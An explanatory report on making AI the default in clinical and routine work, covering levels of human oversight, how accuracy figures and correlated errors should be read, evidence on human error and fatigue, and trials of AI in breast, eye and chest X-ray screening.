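# Reliability and oversight of AI systems as the default in clinical and routine work

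## What does it mean to make AI the default, and what counts as oversight?

In hospitals and offices, artificial intelligence (AI) now does some tasks before any person looks at them, and people then check all, some or none of its output. At Kettering General Hospital in England, software analyses a chest X-ray and the radiology team then judges whether the patient needs further investigation, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*. Sectra's marketplace listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, describes Oxipit's ChestLink as software that picks out adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, reports them and signs them off without a radiologist's read. All other X-rays go to the radiologists' worklist. The team at Kettering may still spot a tumour that its software overlooks, but if ChestLink overlooks one, the patient gets a normal report.

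ChestLink is an example of AI by default, an arrangement in which the AI's output takes effect unless a person steps in.

### From advice to action without a check

Several steps lie between the two hospital arrangements. They differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

1. Advice on request. A person does the task and consults the system as one source among others. Kettering comes close to this: the software looks at the scan unasked, but the decision stays with the team.
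2. A draft that needs sign-off. The system does the task, and a person approves each output before it takes effect. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, describe an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts a clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five per patient. The clinician still reviews the settings before they change.
3. Action that a person can stop. The output takes effect at once unless somebody intervenes. Automated insulin delivery belongs here: the device reads the patient's glucose and adjusts the dose without asking first.
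4. Action audited by sample. Nobody watches the single case, but people later re-examine some of the cases. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software has called normal.
5. Action with no routine check. Errors come to light only when someone complains or comes to harm. A hospital that let software clear X-rays and never looked back at them would be in this position.

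AI becomes the default at the step "action that a person can stop", because from there onwards the process continues if a person does nothing. When the AI only gives advice or a draft, the process stops unless a person acts. One system can work at two steps at once. ChestLink acts alone on the X-rays it classes as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Engineers call passing cases to a person deferral.

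The common terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" match these steps fairly well. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of software agents that write code, a human in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, which is sign-off. A human on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes only on exceptions, which is action that a person can stop. When the human is out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. Auditing by sample doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because the auditor reviews an action too late to prevent it, though perhaps soon enough to call a patient back.

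People also use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. Their definition covers anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product has a human in the loop unless the seller also explains what that person can stop, and when.

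Numbered scales of autonomy were meant to settle such questions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines to the car industry's levels for automated driving. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver sees only failures and risky actions, so most work goes through without sign-off. Medicine has no standard scale of this kind, as *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) points out, and regulators have scales of their own, so a level number means little outside the scale it comes from.

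Some narrow clinical AI systems already act without a person reviewing each decision. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 registered trials and found 184 of systems that can change a treatment in this way. Of these, 125 concerned glucose control. One of the others randomises patients between experienced anaesthetists and a learning algorithm that controls the sedative dose by itself. Language models did most of the sorting, so the counts are approximate, but it is plausible that automation has gone furthest where one steady signal, such as blood glucose, gives the system immediate feedback. Most of the 20 people whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed in the United States in late 2025 said that no clinical AI yet acts by default, and one put current systems at "0% autonomous". The study's conclusion that fully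 autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is too broad, but it may hold for the systems most of the interviewees had in mind, which plan and carry out several steps of clinical reasoning. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) likewise finds no medical agent that fully runs a workflow from image to follow-up.

Office work has moved through the same steps less formally. One interviewee told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that health care start-ups concentrate on billing and insurance approvals because mistakes there seldom injure anyone. In software, 36% of the agent set-ups examined in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* include human approval, mostly for actions that destroy something, affect live systems, move money or reach outsiders. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in industries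 from banking to defence. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as today's rule, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grows.

None of these labels guarantees that the person achieves anything. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and they insist that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. An overseer has to be able to tell that an output is wrong, and needs the time and authority to change it. A clerk who approves four hundred payments an hour may be signing them off without checking any. People also tend to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, which psychologists call automation bias.

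### The case for automation

The argument for letting the machine act starts from the people it would relieve. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, Nash and colleagues report, while Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Much of that reading finds nothing. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at between 1% and 20%, and adds that long runs of normal images may themselves make a radiologist more likely to miss something. Software does not tire, often processes an image within minutes and works through the night. If it took over the normal X-rays, radiologists could spend their time on the difficult ones. (British rules still require a human to sign the report.)

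Cost depends partly on reading time, which AI can reduce substantially. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, compared two ways of reading mammograms, run in parallel. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI method, the AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3. It also raised the number of women called back for further tests by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that the recall rate had stayed within the margin set for it. Some of the time saved on reading is therefore spent on follow-up appointments. Because the standard reading ran in parallel, no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone.

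AI systems don't tire, but this is a weaker argument for making them the default than it seems, because a system can perform consistently and still make many errors. An organisation that hands over a task still needs to know how often the system errs and who will notice when it does. The second question gets harder to answer as automation advances, because removing people from a task tends to remove the checks they provided. Radiology departments have traditionally found mistakes by comparing radiologists' reports, and Nash and colleagues point out that this method is lost once radiologists no longer write reports.

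### What the accuracy figures measure

An invented example illustrates the basic measures. A clinic screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have a disease, using a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Test clears the person | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

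Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader or system flags, here 48 of 60. The other 12 people go undiagnosed. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, here 9,791 of 9,940. The remaining 149 are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 48 of 197, or roughly one in four. The negative predictive value is the share of clearances that are right, here about 99.9%, and it matters most for a system that clears people without human review.

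A test's predictive values depend on how common the illness is among the people tested, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the same clinic used the same software to test 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were ill. It would find 800 of them and wrongly flag 135 healthy people, so 86% of its flags would be right. But it would also clear 200 sick people, so one clearance in 45 would be wrong, compared with one in about 800 before.

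This is why an error rate means little on its own. The test in the table makes 161 errors, or 1.6% of everyone screened. It misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 1.5% of the healthy, and 76% of its flags are wrong. A test that cleared everybody would make only 60 errors, a rate of 0.6%, but it would be worthless because it would miss every sick person.

Published results also leave room to choose which figure to emphasize. In Plesner and colleagues' *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), a study of 1,529 Danish patients, a commercial system flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal chest X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It correctly cleared 120 normal ones, which is 28.0% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all X-rays, and a hospital hoping to save work would care about the smaller figure. A patient might want to know how many of the cleared X-rays were actually abnormal, which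 was 10 of 130, or about one in 13. That figure is less impressive than the sensitivity because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays.

Besides the denominator, a reader needs to know the reference standard, which is whatever the researchers counted as the truth. The Danish study used expert opinion. Two thoracic radiologists classified each X-ray and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Cancer screening studies can use a more objective standard, because a missed tumour usually becomes apparent later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women in England's screening programme for 39 months and counted the cancers that surfaced later. Against that standard, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%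 and Google's AI 54.1%. Counting only the cancers that radiologists found at screening would have left out every cancer that the radiologists as a group had missed.

Most such systems produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. That choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy figures don't measure. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite systems tuned for unsupervised use that reach a sensitivity above 99%, with specificity between 28% and 67%. That trade-off is sensible if a false alarm takes a minute of a radiologist's time and a missed case delays a patient's treatment by a year. In an accounts department the opposite may be true, because delaying a thousand legitimate invoices can do more damage than paying one bad one.

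### Errors that repeat

Even a full set of such figures doesn't show whether errors are correlated. Errors are correlated when two checkers tend to make them on the same cases, or when one system repeats them wherever people use it. A faulty model errs on the same sort of case at every site that runs it until somebody finds the fault, whereas a tired radiologist's errors are limited to one shift in one hospital.

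An average error rate can hide whether failures happen at the same time. If 100 hospitals each have a different reader who performs badly one day in a hundred, then on a typical day one hospital is affected. If they all use the same model instead, and it performs badly equally often, the yearly number of bad hospital-days is unchanged, but all 100 hospitals are affected on the same days. A shared fault may be easier to notice for that reason, and one repair fixes it everywhere, but by then it has reached far more people.

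The value of a second check also depends on how correlated the two checkers' errors are. If each checker misses a share p of cases, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share of cases missed by both is p² + r·p(1 − p). In the example with 60 sick people, if each checker misses 20% and their errors are independent (r = 0), both miss 4%, or about two people. At r = 0.5, both miss 12%, or about seven people. At r = 1, they miss the same 12 people and the second check adds nothing, which is close to what happens when the same model is run twice.

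Human and machine errors overlap too. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Norwegian researchers looked at the 70% of examinations that an AI had scored lowest. These included 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after radiologists have cleared the woman. So the AI was more likely to give low scores to cancers that the radiologists had also missed. Some of those tumours were probably too small at screening for any checker to see. Still, a hospital that assumed the errors were independent would greatly overestimate how many cancers radiologists and AI would catch together.

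Engineers who build checks into automated work try to keep the checker from making the same errors as the system it checks. One telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that the AI that writes code and the AI that guards against its mistakes should come from separate systems, for the same reason that programmers should not test their own code. Another practitioner described checking one language model's output with a different one. The interviews describe these practices but do not measure whether they work. Two models that learned from much the same data may well miss the same errors, so the second model having a different name is no evidence that r is low.

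## How often do people err at clinical and repetitive work, and how much is tiredness to blame?

Whether an AI system is reliable enough to act by default depends partly on how often people get the same work wrong. Human error rates vary widely. When people type the same form twice and compare the versions, about one entry in 700 stays wrong, whereas doctors at first miss more than half of spinal abscesses. Tiredness explains less of this error than people usually assume when they argue for automation, and some of the largest field studies found no loss of accuracy over hours of work.

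### Missed diagnoses

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because a doctor misses a dangerous disease or recognises it late. The researchers calculated this figure instead of counting cases directly. For each of 15 diseases, they multiplied the number of Americans who develop it by the share diagnosed late or never, and then by the share of those who suffer serious harm as a result. They then scaled up the total to cover other diseases. The table gives some of their figures.

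| Disease | Share missed or diagnosed late | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Pneumonia | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Sepsis | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Stroke | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Lung cancer | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% | 5,000 |

The plausible range for the total is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting hospital cases lowers the total to 549,000. The total leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and treatment, and it includes people whom a prompt diagnosis might not have saved.

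Emergency doctors miss spinal abscesses about forty times as often as heart attacks. Tiredness can't explain that gap, because much the same doctors see both conditions on the same shifts. Heart attacks are common and doctors have quick tests for them, while a spinal abscess is rare and often looks like ordinary back pain. Fatigue may still raise all of these rates, but the difficulty of the case clearly matters a great deal.

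As with AI, the error rate depends on the denominator. Doctors miss about 11% of dangerous diseases, but fewer than one visit in 1,000 leads to serious harm, because most patients have nothing dangerous. Hospital inpatients are sicker, and *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%), 43 of whom came to some harm. Radiology and pathology appear safer, with error rates of 2% to 5% according to *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care*. But the overall rate can be low even when many cancers are missed. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers. In the English study with 39 months of follow-up, the first reader missed 56%.

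### Typing, copying and checking

Clinical trials are a good place to measure clerical error, because staff copy large amounts of patient data and auditors compare the copies with the originals. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data from a form, 0.29% of the fields were wrong. With optical scanning, 0.74% were wrong. When staff had to find the facts in a patient's medical record and decide how to enter them, the error rate was 6.57%, more than twenty times the rate for typing. Rates in individual studies of this task ranged from 0.7% to 28%. Most errors in this kind of work therefore seem to come from interpreting the source rather than from mistyping.

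Even a low error rate per field adds up over a whole form. If a form has 100 fields and each has a 0.29% chance of being wrong, about one form in four contains an error. Rates also differ between workplaces. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, four research sites using the same system had error rates from 0.015% to 2.12% of fields. An organisation therefore has to measure its own clerks' error rate to know whether software would make fewer mistakes.

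Reading entries over is a poor way to find typing errors. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets in one of three ways: typing the data once, typing them once and then checking them by eye against the sheets, or double entry, in which people type everything twice and the computer flags each mismatch. The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. Two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for a standard statistic that they calculated from the data.

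Double entry probably works better because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing an error. The same typing mistake seldom occurs twice in the same field, so a computer can find nearly all mistakes by comparing the two entries, and a person looks only at the mismatches. Someone who reads over a finished entry has to stay alert through hundreds of correct fields. Garza and colleagues cite studies in other fields in which human inspectors erred 16% to 30% of the time. An inspector who missed 30% of errors would still remove most of them, so the students probably did worse. Professional clerks might do better, since the students were novices with little at stake. Still, the result is a reason for caution in any office that plans to have staff read over a machine's output.

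Outside the laboratory, double entry has a smaller advantage. In Garza and colleagues' pooled figures, it leaves 0.14% of fields wrong, about half the rate for single entry. The studies behind the two figures covered different data and counted errors differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Double entry also can't catch an error that both typists make, such as misreading the same bad handwriting.

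### Attention over a long watch

The idea that people lose concentration at repetitive work comes largely from radar work in the Second World War. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that British operators began to overlook submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in experiments published in 1948. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours and report each time its hand, which normally moved one position at a time, jumped two. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended that nobody keep watch like this for longer than that. Psychologists call the drop a vigilance decrement.

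Hundreds of laboratory studies have since found the same thing, and workplace rules reflect it. Guidance for British cervical screening laboratories calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airports limit baggage screeners to 20 or 30 minutes at a time. But a lapse in attention is more likely to cause a miss when watching Mackworth's clock than when reading an X-ray. A double jump is over in a moment, so an observer whose mind wanders misses it, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's observers also couldn't slow the clock or choose when to rest, and they knew that no patient would suffer if they missed a signal.

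Control over the pace of work seems to affect whether performance declines over time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies of this vigilance decrement in real work. One was the wartime radar report, and another, of 16 air traffic radar operators, found no decline. In a third, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, but their performance fell over time when bags came through quickly. The fourth, of Norwegian mammogram readers, found a small decline.

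### When the thing to find is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered, overlapping pictures, much like X-rays of luggage. They missed four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Cancer is even rarer in North American breast screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women.

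One explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up each search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Some of the misses may be simpler slips, in which someone who has pressed the "nothing there" button a hundred times in a row presses it again before they have finished looking. People can catch some of these slips if they get a chance to correct their last answer.

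Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how experts read the same cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set of images where it was common. They missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the other set, as HealthManagement reports in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Scientific American's article suggests from this that rarity might explain about half of all missed cancers, which is a large claim to base on one set of specially chosen cases. However, there is good evidence that people miss rare items more often. In an airport screening game, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

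Since rarity is the cause, shorter shifts would not cure the problem. Telling people to concentrate doesn't help much either, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to reduce. If software removes the clearly normal images, disease becomes more common among those that remain, and radiologists may miss less of it. But people who check the output of a good system are looking for rare errors, so they may miss them for the same reason.

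### Does judgement get worse during the day?

There is good evidence that losing a night's sleep causes mistakes. In a 2004 trial in intensive care, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that interns made serious medical errors more often on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule without such shifts. There is much weaker evidence that tiredness causes mistakes on ordinary working days, for example when someone reads the fortieth image of the morning.

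Many researchers have looked for evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that making repeated decisions wears people down until they choose whatever is easiest. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift but about 20% of the last. Fatigue could explain these patterns, but so could differences between the patients seen earlier and later.

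In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 231,076 calls that 174 nurses took on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and callers reach one group or the other more or less at random. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for six and a half hours and taken 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four.

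The morning nurses showed no meaningful increase in either of the expected signs of decision fatigue: falling back on their usual rating for each kind of complaint, and giving higher ratings to be safe. Comparing calls just before and just after a break also showed no such effect. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect.

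In the same data, nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at about eight in the morning and to 19.3% at about six in the evening. The increase is more likely due to different people calling in the evening, when local clinics are closed, than to decision fatigue, although a researcher could easily conclude that fatigue was the cause.

Andersson and colleagues tested whether the ratings shifted but did not check whether they were correct, so they could have missed a tired nurse who rated some callers too high and others too low. The nurses also used decision-support software, which may have kept their judgements steady.

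### The English mammogram trial

Breast screening offers a better test, because researchers can check whether the readers were right. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order. If both tire towards the end of a batch, they are more likely to make errors on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple remedy: having the two readers start from opposite ends. For a year at each of 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

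Reversing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had hoped for five extra cancers per 10,000 women, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than four. Individual readers did not find fewer cancers as they worked through a batch, but they recalled fewer women for further tests, with the rate falling from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth woman.

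At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where this was impossible. However, the batches were short. Reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, and Mackworth's observers did not falter until they had worked for about that long.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data in 2024, looking at longer sessions in which readers assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. This time they also counted cancers found within three years of a clear result. The share of cancers that readers caught did not change measurably over the session. Their time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the two-hundredth woman. Since they caught about as many cancers, most of the recalls they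 avoided were false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the two recall rates amounts to 28,400 recalls.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think it more likely that readers become less willing to call a woman back during a session than that practice makes them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In England, readers seem to miss few extra cancers as a result, perhaps because they begin by recalling women on very slight signs. Readers elsewhere may miss more. In the Norwegian study of 610,104 women, readers gave 19% fewer false alarms after 100 cases but also found about 5% fewer cancers. That study could not count the cancers readers missed, and harder cases may have been concentrated at one point in the session.

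The English results apply to trained specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year and can pause when they feel tired. Their steady performance doesn't show how they would do at a pace someone else set. The older experiments may still be the better guide to that kind of work.

### Which errors would a tireless machine remove?

Software should help most with copying errors. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a program that extracted numbers from 100 structured lung-function reports gave fully reproducible results, while manual extraction with double entry produced six errors in 1,100 values, five of them typing mistakes. Image-reading software with a fixed threshold also applies the same threshold to the first image and the two-hundredth, however rare the disease. Language models don't tire either, but Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary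 Vulnerabilities* that the same model can give different answers to the same question on repeated runs.

Much diagnostic error has causes other than tiredness. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* lists unusual forms of disease, delayed tests and failures of communication, and cites a study in which faulty perception or reasoning contributed to 74% of errors. Even a well-rested doctor can settle on the first plausible diagnosis and stop looking, and Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes do something similar.

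Missing information is even harder for software to overcome. One of the inpatients in the 2026 study came to hospital after two weeks of mental decline. A brain scan after a fall two weeks earlier had pointed to possible dementia, and the emergency team decided not to repeat it, so there was no new scan for software to read. A system with access to the whole record might have suggested one, but only if somebody had recorded the fall and the speed of the decline. Poor handover causes the same problem, because a drug or an allergy that the last team failed to record is missing for both the software and the next doctor.

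Some cases are hard. Even a rested radiologist may miss a faint tumour in dense tissue, and AI may well miss it too, since radiologists and AI tend to miss some of the same tumours. Newman-Toker and colleagues do not separate their total of 795,000 harms by cause, so we can't tell from it how many a system that doesn't tire would prevent.

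## How accurate is AI at reading scans and screening for disease?

In breast screening, radiologists who use AI find more cancers than those who don't, and need far fewer readings. There is less evidence on AI that clears patients by itself. Its accuracy figures depend heavily on the threshold its users choose and the share of patients who are ill.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness but often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many miss. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for the disease in ordinary clinics without a doctor interpreting the images.

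A clinic assistant with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye. Software checks their quality while the patient is still there, and the assistant retakes any that fail, using eye drops to widen the pupils if necessary. Other algorithms then look for signs of disease. If they detect more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another test in 12 months. Patients whose photographs remain unusable also go to a specialist, without a result from the software.

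Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and published the results in 2018. They compared its decisions with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. It therefore missed about one in eight people who needed a referral. Roughly a quarter of the participants had the disease, so the system was wrong about one in 23 of the people it cleared. In ordinary use, those patients would wait a year for their next test.

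Later results for such systems vary widely. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system in Thai clinics and reported that 21% of 1,838 images failed the quality check, often because of poor lighting. In a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) measured a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists.

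An imperfect test can find more disease than a better one if more patients take it. In a trial with 164 young people, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic completed it. Only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist instead had an examination within six months.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, a system called Transpara scored the mammograms first, and the score determined how many radiologists read them.

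*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scored examinations from 1 to 10. The researchers calibrated it so that each whole-number score covered about a tenth of examinations.

| AI score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | Score only |
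| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest scores. The radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could see the score from the start but were to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading, so they could form their own view first.

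*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the earlier counts.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
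| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly succeeded, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

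The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

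Some evidence suggests that most of the 76 extra cancers were clinically important. Of these, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless. If AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones in the AI group.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial did not test AI alone. The 44% saving came almost entirely from dropping the second reader. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals. The trial also cannot separate the effects of the score, the marks and the sorting, because the AI group had all three. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 11 of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Less experienced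 readers might gain more from the AI's help, but its wrong suggestions might also mislead them more often.

Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in this way, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Researchers have tested what happens if no radiologist reads the chest X-rays that software classes as normal. In the Danish study of ChestLink by Plesner and colleagues, the software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports identified 72.3%. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* puts this difference in its headline, but the gap mostly reflects different aims. The radiologists correctly cleared 91.8% of the normal X-rays and the software only 28%. The researchers point out that radiologists would also miss very little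 if they flagged almost everything.

The comparison also penalized the radiologists for leaving out minor findings that these hospitals don't routinely report, which made up 64% of the abnormalities missing from their reports. The gap was much smaller for critical findings. The software detected 99.8% of them, and the radiologists' reports included 93.5%. According to RSNA, the software missed only one critical finding, a faint pneumonia that the radiologist's report had also missed.

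In a second Danish study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested another commercial tool at different sensitivity settings on X-rays from 1,961 patients, of which 1,231 were abnormal. At 99.9% sensitivity, the tool correctly cleared 24.5% of the normal X-rays, or about 179, and missed about one abnormal X-ray. At 98% sensitivity, it cleared 52.7%, or about 385, and missed about 25. The looser setting would therefore spare radiologists from reading about 206 more normal X-rays but miss about 23 more abnormal ones, or one for every nine additional normal X-rays cleared.

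Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the misses are. To compare them, the researchers set the tool's sensitivity to 87.2%, matching the radiologists' reports, so that each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or a radiologist's report. The AI's misses were more severe on average. Plesner suggests this is because radiologists also use what they know about the patient, such as the reason for the X-ray, while the tool had only the image.

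An AI tool has to miss fewer abnormal X-rays than radiologists do just to cause the same amount of harm. According to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, the tool missed critical findings in just over 1% of cases at a sensitivity of 95.4%, which matched the radiologists' rate. At sensitivities of 98% and above, it had fewer critical misses than the radiologists.

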